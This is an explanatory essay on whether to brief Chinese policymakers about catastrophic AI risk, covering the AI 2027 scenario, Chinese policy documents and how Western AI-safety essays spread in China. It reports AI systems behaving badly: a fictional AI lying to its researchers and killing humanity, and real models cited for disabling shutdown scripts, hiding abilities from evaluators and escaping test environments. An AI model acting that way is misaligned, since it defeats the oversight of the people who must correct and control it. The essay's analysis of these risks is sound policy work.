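# Whether to Brief Chinese Policymakers on Catastrophic AI Risk

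## What briefing Chinese policymakers would mean

Some forecasters and AI researchers have written detailed accounts of how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Someone who finds such an account credible may have to decide whether to explain it to officials of a rival state such as China. Explaining it could help, because Chinese officials who understand the danger may slow their own programs or agree on limits with the United States. It could also do harm, because the same account describes a technology that might determine which country holds power, and officials may respond by trying to build it first.

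In this debate, a catastrophic-risk scenario is a concrete account of how advanced AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power. Briefing means deliberately explaining such a scenario to officials or their advisers. The officials belong to the party-state, which consists of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the government bodies it directs.

*AI 2027* is the usual example of such a scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, published it in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. About a million people visited the scenario's web page in the first few weeks, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

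### The ideas behind the scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for AGI may still agree about the technology. Superintelligence is AI better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such a system would also learn on the job from no more data than a person needs, while working faster and more cheaply.

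An intelligence explosion would connect the two. In such an explosion, AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, producing better AI systems that speed it up further. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) tracks this with a multiplier, the number of months of progress without AI help that fit into one month with it. The multiplier is 4 when AI can replace the best human programmers, so a year of research takes three months. It is 25 when AI can replace the best AI researchers, which cuts the year to about two weeks, and 2,000 at superintelligence, which cuts it to under five hours.

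Whether the loop can run that fast is disputed. Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, argues that most important software advances need large amounts of computing power to discover and work only at large scale, which would slow the loop however many automated researchers a company had. A member of the AI Futures team, answering readers on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that researchers can get most of the relevant insights from small experiments. Neither side had a decisive test to cite in that exchange.

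Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In these scenarios it usually results from misalignment, where a system ends up with goals other than the ones its developers meant to give it. In another reply on Astral Codex Ten, the team describes how this could happen. They expect companies to train AI mostly on long, difficult coding and mathematics problems, with people and other AI models grading the results, and to add a little training in honesty and ethics. They think this may well produce a drive to look successful rather than a drive to be honest. Alexander, who is less sure, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that he put the chance of doom at about 20 percent, the lowest on the team, and that alignment might come more or less by default.

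### The story of AI 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2026 China is falling behind because it lacks computing power, so it sends every new AI chip it can make or smuggle to one enormous site, which holds about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then research. China, now behind in software as well, steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and let anyone who has them run it. The US government notices the theft and draws closer to OpenBrain.

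Meanwhile OpenBrain's AI has become misaligned. It lies to the company's researchers about their work on reading its internal processes, because that work could expose it once complete. Evidence of the misalignment leaks and causes an outcry. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the executives and defense officials who must decide whether to stop would lose a great deal of power by stopping.

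In the race ending, they continue. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, the AI directs a rapid build-up of robots, and once it has enough of them, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. By then China also has a superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker than the American one, and the American side offers it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

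A Chinese official would find two warnings in *AI 2027*. In the race ending, misaligned AI kills Chinese and Americans alike, which is a reason to cooperate. In the slowdown ending, the happy one, an American committee controls humanity's future, which gives Beijing a reason to fear an American lead even if alignment is solved. *AI 2027* itself concludes that a race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or effective surrender by the country behind. According to a reply from the AI 2027 team on Astral Codex Ten, a world war broke out in about 15 percent of roughly 40 tabletop exercises, and the team thought a deal or some kind of coup was more likely.

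Five people spent more than half a year on this scenario, running war games to work out the later stages and taking comments from over a hundred readers. Kokotajlo still calls the probability of this exact sequence extremely small, and soon after publication his own median date for AGI was 2028, with several colleagues nearer 2031. The politics got less work than the technology. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun pointed out that the project had detailed forecasts of computing power but none of what Chinese policymakers would do. Kokotajlo answered that the readers had included think-tank staff in Washington, congressional staffers and AI policy people, but he mentioned no China specialist. Anyone who took the scenario to Beijing would be showing Chinese officials an account of their own government that was largely guesswork by Americans.

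### Why "waking up the world" includes China

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was partly meant to "wake up the world". Leaders of AI companies say publicly that they are building superhuman systems and may be a few years from success, and many of their employees believe them. He wanted people outside the companies to see what those employees expect, including the theft of model weights and an arms race.

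Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing Kokotajlo, asked why China had not yet woken up. In this debate, "waking up" means that a government comes to treat advanced AI as decisive for national survival. Kokotajlo replied that many governments were already waking up, to varying degrees. He thought a government would eventually regard a rival's intelligence explosion much as a country without nuclear weapons regards a hostile neighbor's nuclear program. The fear might be greater, because strong norms discourage the use of nuclear weapons, but no such norm protects a country from its neighbor's superintelligence.

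That answer shows the difficulty with the aim. A government can become alarmed about losing control of AI or about losing to a rival that has it. The first concern favors slowing down, while the second, held alone, favors speeding up. A scenario like *AI 2027* conveys both concerns, and a reader in Beijing could come away with either.

AI 2027 includes a briefing that leads to acceleration, though the official is American. OpenBrain alarms the president by demonstrating what its AI can do, then uses his alarm to get faster approvals for itself and trouble for its competitors. Kokotajlo explained to Patel that keeping quiet would be risky for the company, since the president might find out anyway and punish it. The episode is speculative, and OpenBrain wants speed, which a safety-minded briefer would not. Still, AI 2027 is the best-known warning, and it suggests that a frightened head of government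 could well choose to accelerate.

### Five ways of informing

People who say that someone should "tell the Chinese" can mean quite different acts, which vary in who can carry them out and how reversible they are.

Anyone can publish. An author controls the wording but can't choose who reads the text, or recall it once others have copied it. The author can correct it later, as Kokotajlo did when he moved his dates, but corrections rarely reach as many people as the original. For a scenario already online in English, the only decision left is whether to do anything more.

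Anyone who reads both languages can translate a text without the author's involvement. Translation also changes content. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, one Chinese translation of a Western essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and a Chinese post on *AI 2027* gave an abridged timeline that omitted everything about China. A reader of that post could learn about runaway AI without learning about the race with China. An author who dislikes such a version can commission a better one but cannot withdraw the first.

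A private briefing by outsiders requires an official, or an adviser to one, who is willing to listen, which rules out most people who might want to give one. A reader on Astral Codex Ten, who is Chinese, has a doctorate in computational biology and works in applied AI in San Francisco, offered to engage with Chinese policymakers and even to become one. Few volunteers have that combination of language and technical knowledge. The briefer can choose the audience, leave things out and answer objections on the spot, but can't take back what was said. The version that moves up through a ministry will also be a note written by someone else. If the briefing does harm, the briefer can limit it by declining a second meeting but can't undo it.

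Expert dialogue can take the form of Track 2 talks, which include only experts from outside government, or Track 1.5 talks, which also include officials. Universities, research institutes and retired officials can hold these talks if they find partners in China. Chinese researchers who already work on these risks take part as colleagues and make their own arguments. Dialogue is the easiest of the five acts to adjust because participants can disclose a little at a time, hear the reaction and stop, though they can't take back what they have already said. It is also slow, which matters if forecasts that leave only a few years are right.

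A government notification can come only from a government, through Track 1 channels such as the official US-China talks on AI. Chinese officials would read it as evidence of what Washington believes and intends, so it carries more weight than any private person's warning. It is also the hardest kind of briefing to undo, because Beijing would read a retraction as a signal too. Kokotajlo has moved toward this kind of contact. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a later interview, report his view that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his team's follow-up, AI 2040, calls for a verified slowdown by both countries. Beijing could check such an invitation against the regulation already in place in the United States, which is evidence a private briefer cannot offer.

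### What the authors have said about Chinese readers

The most direct statement is a reply in the Astral Codex Ten thread. A reader asked whether the team had considered talking to the Chinese, whether informing the CCP would be dangerous, and whether not informing it might be more dangerous. A team member replied that they had various Chinese friends but had not considered talking to the CCP. The member would "weakly guess" that leaving the CCP uninformed was more dangerous.

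The guess rests on two claims. The first is that the CCP will find out in the next few years anyway, because AI progress will not be fast enough to escape its notice. Progress that fast would be extremely dangerous, and someone would have to prevent it at all costs. The second is that the sooner the CCP learns, the sooner negotiations can begin.

The reply considers only half of the effects of a briefing. If Chinese officials will find out regardless, a briefing mostly means they find out sooner, which could bring forward a race as well as negotiations. The premise that they will learn anyway makes the decision to brief them less important, but it doesn't show whether a briefing would do more good than harm. The reply was also a quick, openly tentative answer to a reader, and nobody should cite it as the group's considered policy.

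In another reply in the thread, the team ruled out direct outreach, saying that it publishes online for a broad audience and that the work was already making its way to Europe and China. Other commenters, probably readers, added that the CCP is not a unitary group, that an outsider would struggle to identify the right members, and that a native Chinese speaker should handle any approach. Elsewhere in the thread, the team said that governments behind in the race, including China's, have much more reason than Washington to push for a global pause, since their alternative is American dominance. This claim about incentives assumes that the trailing government doubts it can catch up.

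The two long interviews from 2025 touch on related questions but not on briefing Chinese policymakers. Patel asked why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would wake up to superintelligence, and the answers dealt with Trump. Kokotajlo also told him that he had once favored secrecy in AI research, so that a responsible developer could build a lead and use it for safety work. He had since lost faith that any company would do so, and now preferred openness, with perhaps 100 to 500 alignment experts across companies and nonprofits checking the work instead of ten inside one company. He argued for openness toward the public and the research community and did not extend the argument to foreign governments.

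He told Sun he feared that AI companies would cite the scenario to justify cutting corners, with "But China!" as the excuse, and that the thought kept him up at night a bit. He published anyway because he thought the companies would find some excuse without him, and because staying silent would be like knowing that a bus was headed for a cliff and telling no one in case the driver hit the accelerator. The comparison only partly fits briefing Beijing, because there are two drivers watching each other, and one who brakes alone may expect the other to pull ahead.

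Anyone deciding whether to brief Chinese officials does best to start with what those officials already believe, because a briefing that repeats it wastes the meeting and may insult them. The next question is what they would learn without a briefing, which determines how much time a briefing could gain or lose. Comparing the risks of speaking and staying silent requires both answers. That comparison then guides what to say and what to withhold, and the content narrows the choice of whom to tell.

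## Find out what Chinese officials already believe

A briefer has to know which ideas about AI risk would be new to Chinese officials, because a briefing can't persuade them of what they already believe. An official who has read the Chinese government's own guidance on AI escaping human control will learn little from an American who explains the idea from scratch. But the same official may never have considered that AI could automate AI research within a few years.

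A Chinese official can hold any of four beliefs about AI without holding the others: that it matters to the economy, that AGI is near, that AI would decide a military contest, and that AI might escape human control. People who ask whether Beijing "gets it" tend to treat these as one belief. An official who expects AGI soon and thinks it would win wars, but doesn't worry about control, has a strong reason to race. One who worries about control but thinks AGI is decades away sees nothing urgent to do.

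Some sources are also closer to the leadership than others. Xi Jinping's speeches and published accounts of Politburo meetings are the closest, followed by documents from the party center and the State Council (China's cabinet), including the five-year plan, then ministry rules, and then guidance from technical committees. Advisers and company founders speak for themselves, though the leadership listens to some advisers. Even Xi's speeches show only what the leadership wants the public to hear.

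### AI as an engine of growth

Chinese officials certainly hold the first belief. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy through 2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute made that count for DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan.

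China's main campaign to put AI to work in industry, science, public services and government is called "AI+". In July 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) described it as still closer to a rallying cry than a program, with local governments filling in the content. A month later the State Council issued a full policy with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of mass unemployment has risen sharply in two years and, as best he can tell, has reached senior party officials. That is a real worry about AI, but it isn't evidence that Beijing also fears mass death or loss of control.

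A briefer who argues for slowing down will also encounter an old party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) reports often hearing it from scholars and policy advisers. Anyone who accepts it sees a slowdown as a danger in itself.

### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that AGI has been a goal of the Chinese Communist Party since 2017 and is now central to its AI strategy. He says the party wants both wide deployment, for growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research, to develop a general AI that China controls itself. He rejects the common view that Beijing cares only about applications.

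His evidence is strongest for local governments and gets weaker toward the top of the national government. In 2020, two national ministries and the Beijing city government backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), partly through robotics and brain-inspired systems. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions with the term in their titles, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into five subfields. These governments plainly want something they call AGI, though local officials can also gain money and promotions by using a fashionable label.

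The ministry evidence is weaker. Johnson cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told its officials to plan for 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 (general-purpose large models and industry-specific large models), and he concludes that AGI had entered the "operating system of national industrial strategy". But a general-purpose model here is one that serves many users, like the model behind a chatbot, while an industry-specific model is trained for a field such as steelmaking. A ministry can want both without aiming to match the human mind.

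Much the same is true of the State Council's AI+ policy. The passages Johnson quotes concern AI agents, smart devices and models for scientific research. He calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", but none of the passages contains the Chinese term for AGI. His reading of the 2017 plan relies partly on its call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). Engineers use "generalization" to mean performing well on data not seen in training, which they also want from narrow systems such as face recognition.

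Johnson has to infer nearly everything about Xi's own views. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in his 2018 speech, but thinks the speech assumed the ambition to build it. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势) in AI. Johnson takes this as tacit endorsement of AGI, but a leader who valued AI only for its use in factories could have said the same thing.

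The 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out after Johnson wrote, supports his case because it is a central document that does use 通用人工智能. Two contributors to DigiChina's forum read the phrase differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes it to mean AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the forum, translates it as "general-purpose" AI, meaning a tool with many uses rather than the human-like intelligence Americans usually have in mind. The Chinese phrase allows both readings, and the Beijing institute with the phrase in its name does use it to mean human-like cognition, so Costigan can't settle the matter by translation alone.

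Costigan's better evidence is that the planners encourage only the "exploration of development pathways" toward 通用人工智能, and that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's priorities, omits the term. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but isn't staking the country's future on it. Her reading fits the public record better than Johnson's.

The public record could be misleading, however. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, Irene Zhang points out that China kept its nuclear weapons and satellite program highly classified in its early years. If leaders came to see AI in the same way, they might well say less about it. Silence therefore does not necessarily mean indifference, though it is not enough to infer that China has a secret AGI program.

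A briefer needs to know what Beijing expects from AI, but both sides mostly argue about what it wants, and the documents offer very little evidence of its expectations. Johnson's milestones belong to the AI+ campaign and are not an official forecast of AGI. The boldest prediction he quotes, that AGI is "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal, comes from the chief executive of Alibaba, which sells AI. An American briefer who thinks AGI is a few years away should therefore assume that officials will find the timing the most surprising part of the message and the part they are most likely to doubt.

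### Military advantage

The third belief has the weakest evidence of the four. The five-year plan is full of military language, such as the calls Chorzempa quotes to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the "strategic initiative", but Chinese planners write about many industries this way. Xi's 2018 remark about a strategic lever concerned scientific and economic competition.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the most pointed statement in a magazine published under the internet regulator in September 2026. He called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian account of reporting by The Washington Post. He also complained that some countries invoke national security to deny others advanced technology. Chen's job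 as head of China's main intelligence service is to look for rivalry, but even he did not claim that whoever builds the best AI wins for good.

In the same month, however, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. A country that is behind in military AI has an interest in urging caution, whatever its generals think.

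None of this amounts to the fear Kokotajlo expects a rival's intelligence explosion to cause. The armed forces' writing would be a better place to look for it, so a briefer should have a specialist read that writing before the first meeting. If senior officials do not yet have this fear, a careless briefing could give it to them.

### Loss of control

The official record is much fuller than many foreigners assume, although translation can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. For years leaders asked for AI that was "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control, and gave little thought to whether the systems were technically safe. The word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), can describe anything from an AI agent deleting the wrong files to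 a machine escaping human control altogether.

Xi has spoken about AI risk several times. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI could bring risks and challenges never met before (前所未遇风险挑战). One phrase he has used shows how an idea can travel from experts to the top leadership. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Two years later Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, and he used them again at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the Shanghai speech he also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He raised four "questions posed by our times", the first of which was "How to get along with thinking machines?" (quoted in Lin and Chen 2026, *From digital to embodied intelligence*, an interview in the state-run Global Times).

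Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, spoke in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and warned of "serious consequences" if governance fell behind. The Standard covered the speech in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Neither man described how control might fail or said that people might die as a result.

A party document from July 2024 gives some idea of the scale of harm the leadership has in mind. It was issued after the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior party leaders that sets economic and social policy, and it called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that this clause followed passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. This placement suggests that the drafters had in mind large threats to public safety rather than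 politically awkward chatbots. An official explainer then made this less clear by listing jobs, privacy and international norms.

The fullest account comes from below the top leadership. TC260, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published a safety framework each September since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first two editions. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before any of this happens.

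TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, stating in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency toward recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. This is close to the premise of *AI 2027*. The framework proposes research toward shared guidelines on catastrophic risk (灾难性风险). A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

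The rest of the text makes it hard to conclude from those passages that the Chinese government agrees with Kokotajlo. The drafters call promoting AI innovation the first priority (第一要务) in the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risk. They illustrate their principle on "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) with misbehaving AI agents. Their list of risks also includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software, so the committee treats American policy as an AI safety problem.

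The framework's authority is limited as well. It is guidance without the force of law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026). *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the state news agency's announcement, reports that the committee drafted the framework with research institutes and companies.

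Even so, the drafters were taking their cues from Xi. They say the framework is meant to help answer his four questions, and they repeat his list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems almost word for word. Xi also spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks", the same categories TC260 uses, and TC260 lists AI escaping human control as a derivative risk. Xi has clearly approved the general concern, but nothing he has said in public settles whether he has absorbed TC260's specific worry about self-improving AI.

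More binding rules address more immediate problems. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. It requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior and leaves final decisions to users. China has also started to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, The Standard's version of the Reuters report. An engineer could comply with all of these rules without believing that superintelligence is possible.

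### How officials reacted to Mythos

In 2026, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and others in its class seem to have heightened two different fears in separate parts of the Chinese government. Mythos can find and exploit software weaknesses well enough that the White House began, in effect, to approve frontier models before release. Chen, the state security minister, wrote in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. He was worried about American models that work as intended. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had raised a worry about control, warning of frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

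Four writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated what Beijing would do once a Chinese company built a model of this class. They considered three outcomes: the company could release the model openly, the state could stage access, starting with ministries and trusted firms, or the state could keep the model secret for its own use. Three of the four put staged access first or tied for first, at between 45 and 65 percent. Zhang gave secrecy 45 percent. These numbers are informed guesses, and even full-time specialists disagreed this much about how frightened Beijing would be and how it would respond.

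The evidence on how seriously Chinese officials take AI risk is mixed. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the economic planning agency, paraphrased Xi's message as "manage and control risks, strengthen prevention" (管控风险、强化预防), and in July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Yet Kimi K3, a powerful open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out that summer with no visible scrutiny. The following month it bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

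The appearance of ChatGPT in late 2022 was an earlier shock. Chinese leaders realized they had fallen behind while their economy was weak. In April 2023, regulators drafted rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all training data and output were true and accurate. They softened the rules by July, after scholars and companies objected. Singer and Sheehan, both of the Carnegie Endowment, see a pattern in which leaders loosen control when China looks technologically weak and tighten it when China looks strong. The pattern rests on only a few policy cycles, but it suggests that officials who hear mainly that America is far ahead may respond by removing restraints.

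### How officials and advisers reacted to calls for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and over a thousand employees of AI companies said safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese media gave this some coverage and officials made no statement. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that made the same case but also asked for tighter chip controls on China and called the Chinese Communist Party a threat. Within days, China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script".

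The comparison is imperfect, since Amodei's essay was also more prominent and more detailed. But Zhuang found that the official attacks focused overwhelmingly on what Amodei had said about China and barely discussed the idea of slowing down. Similarly, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a state media article, quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

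On September 15, a day after the fearmongering remark, the same foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people suppose. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that Beijing will not slow down on American companies' terms because it suspects them of trying to lock in their lead. Enikos' *Κίνα*, which relays both remarks from The Guardian, gives no reason to think they conflict. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Because he and Wagner come from the same organization, their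 views amount to a single assessment.

Advisers matter more in China than in Washington. Sheehan notes that the government consults academics and gives them seats on advisory bodies, while company executives shape public debate less than they do in the United States. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western scientists in writing a 2023 paper that named human extinction as a possible outcome of unchecked AI. Some influential members of the policy community have told the Carnegie researchers privately that they are increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

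Gao Wen is the adviser to study most closely. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and in 2018 he led the Politburo's study session on AI. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that self-improving AGI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. By July 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. In December 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

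Gao has known the argument for at least five years and has briefed the Politburo, but he still does not want to slow down. Anyone who hopes that a clear explanation of the intelligence explosion will be enough to change Chinese policy has to explain why it has not changed Gao's position. He may accept the danger but think it is far off. That explanation may be becoming less plausible, since the panelists in Hong Kong agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps build its successors. Gong Ke, another senior adviser, said there that evidence and the market should set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation as an industry that keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting in AI. An adviser with these views is more likely to be persuaded by a documented accident than by a story about 2027.

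### Signs that the leadership's view has shifted

A briefer should recheck these before any meeting, because the picture changed several times in 2026 alone.

- Xi or the Politburo refers by name to 通用人工智能, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. This would be the strongest sign that the leadership has taken up the specific idea. It could reflect ambition as easily as fear, so the sentences around the term matter more than the term.
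- The annual government work report includes AGI, or planners replace "explore" with a target and a date. That would suggest a belief that AGI is near. The Chinese phrase can still mean general-purpose AI, and local officials will repeat it whatever they believe.
- Regulators gain the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model because of its capabilities. A binding rule costs something, which makes it better evidence than a speech. A rule "against loss of control" may turn out to cover only faulty agents or cyberattacks.
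- The state delays or restricts a Chinese model of Mythos's class. Officials might do so out of caution, or to keep a weapon for themselves. An open release would not prove indifference either, because developers talk to regulators informally and may have had approval.
- The authorities impose more secrecy on AI researchers. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports already, and wider restrictions could mean that leaders see AI as decisive for national power. They could also mean ordinary concern about trade secrets and poached staff.
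- China agrees with the United States on which AI accidents each must report, and then reports one. The two governments announced a notification mechanism in September 2026, but its status was unclear by December. Joining talks proves less than reporting an accident would, since Beijing also attends such meetings to avoid exclusion from global rule-making.
- Gao Wen or another adviser of his rank publicly supports a slower pace. Sheehan's history suggests that such views can reach official documents within a few years. A single adviser may also be speaking for himself, or telling a foreign audience what it hopes to hear.

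## Trace how published work reaches Chinese readers

Chinese officials may have already encountered some of these ideas through summaries of English-language essays that Chinese websites published on their own initiative. Anyone considering briefing Beijing should know how this happens, because the officials they brief may have read a version of the argument that its author would not recognize.

### From an English website to a Chinese forum

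*AI 2027* came out in English on April 3, 2025. Less than a day later, AI Era (新智元), an account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a summary in Chinese. AI Era wrote in the headline that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, republished the summary. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong later that month, traced these steps.

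AI Era's timeline starts in late 2025 with the world's most expensive AI. AI automates programming in early 2026 and replaces some jobs late that year, and AGI arrives in July 2027. By December, an AI called Agent-5 is consolidating power, and people have a few months left to control their future. The timeline never mentions China, so its readers learn that AI may take over, but not that a race gave people a reason to allow it.

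The rest of the article was fairly skeptical. It quoted critics, including the AI researcher Ali Farhadi, and called some of the forecasters' views extreme, citing Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity.

AI Era also said the scenario was 76 pages long, when it is 71. Several other Chinese items repeated the mistake, which suggests their writers borrowed from its summary or from each other. One editor's cuts can spread the same way, and a dozen Chinese articles may represent far fewer independent readings of the English text.

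Chinese readers could still find the original, since its website opened in China without special software. On Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site, a thread about the forecast had 155,480 views when the LessWrong study recorded it. Users there discussed what AI Era had left out, and many resented China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Some called the forecast "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A few urged Beijing to be tougher on the United States in response. One user took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. Zhihu users don't represent Chinese officials, but the thread suggests how Chinese readers can react to the uncut story.

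### Why two studies disagree about the audience

The LessWrong study searched the major Chinese platforms and described nine items in detail, nearly all from April 4 to 7, 2025: the AI Era article, the Zhihu thread, two videos and five posts on blogs and other sites. It concluded that engagement was low. One video had 105 views, and a post on Juejin, a site for programmers, had 24. The only full Chinese translation it found, apparently made by Google's Gemini 2.5 model, also had 105 views.

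The study that AI Frontiers published in May 2026 was larger. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays. These were *AI 2027*; Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for an American AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project; "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligence; and "The Adolescence of Technology", which Dario Amodei published in January 2026. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The author estimated that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each had over a million readers in total, and that each of the other two had hundreds of thousands.

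Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The LessWrong study judged items one at a time within days of publication, and most of them were small blogs or videos. It had no readership figures for Sina Finance or The Paper, which may well have reached more people than all the blogs together. Its own Zhihu thread is also hard to reconcile with the finding that engagement was low across the board. AI Frontiers added up views over a longer period and across more prominent outlets. Interest may also have grown over time. The newer essays got more coverage, perhaps because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made advanced AI a bigger topic in China.

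The AI Frontiers total is the better guide to how many people the essays reached, but it is an estimate based on page views, which count repeat visits by the same person and visits that last only ten seconds.

AI Frontiers also reports that 85 percent of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content, and describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. The 85 percent shows that Chinese outlets weren't campaigning against these ideas, but it is little evidence of whether the ideas persuaded anyone. A writer can summarize a forecast faithfully because it is alarming and draws readers, without believing it.

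Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, although all four essays discuss it at length. The figure was 60 percent (roughly a dozen articles) for *AI 2027* and 18 percent (about four) for Amodei's essay. With just over 20 articles on each, a few more either way would change the percentages a lot. Still, the LessWrong study points the same way, since five of its nine items discussed the race, by its descriptions. The difference between the two essays may be partly due to their form. *AI 2027* is a story driven by the race, while Amodei goes through a series of risks, and an editor can cut one of those without the omission being obvious.

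### What Chinese versions leave out

Some writers change only the wording. One headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in Amodei's essay. A blogger named Liu Wei thinly disguised China as 东大 ("East Big") but still discussed the theft of model weights and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. His account is unusually full, though the LessWrong authors suspect that he lives outside mainland China.

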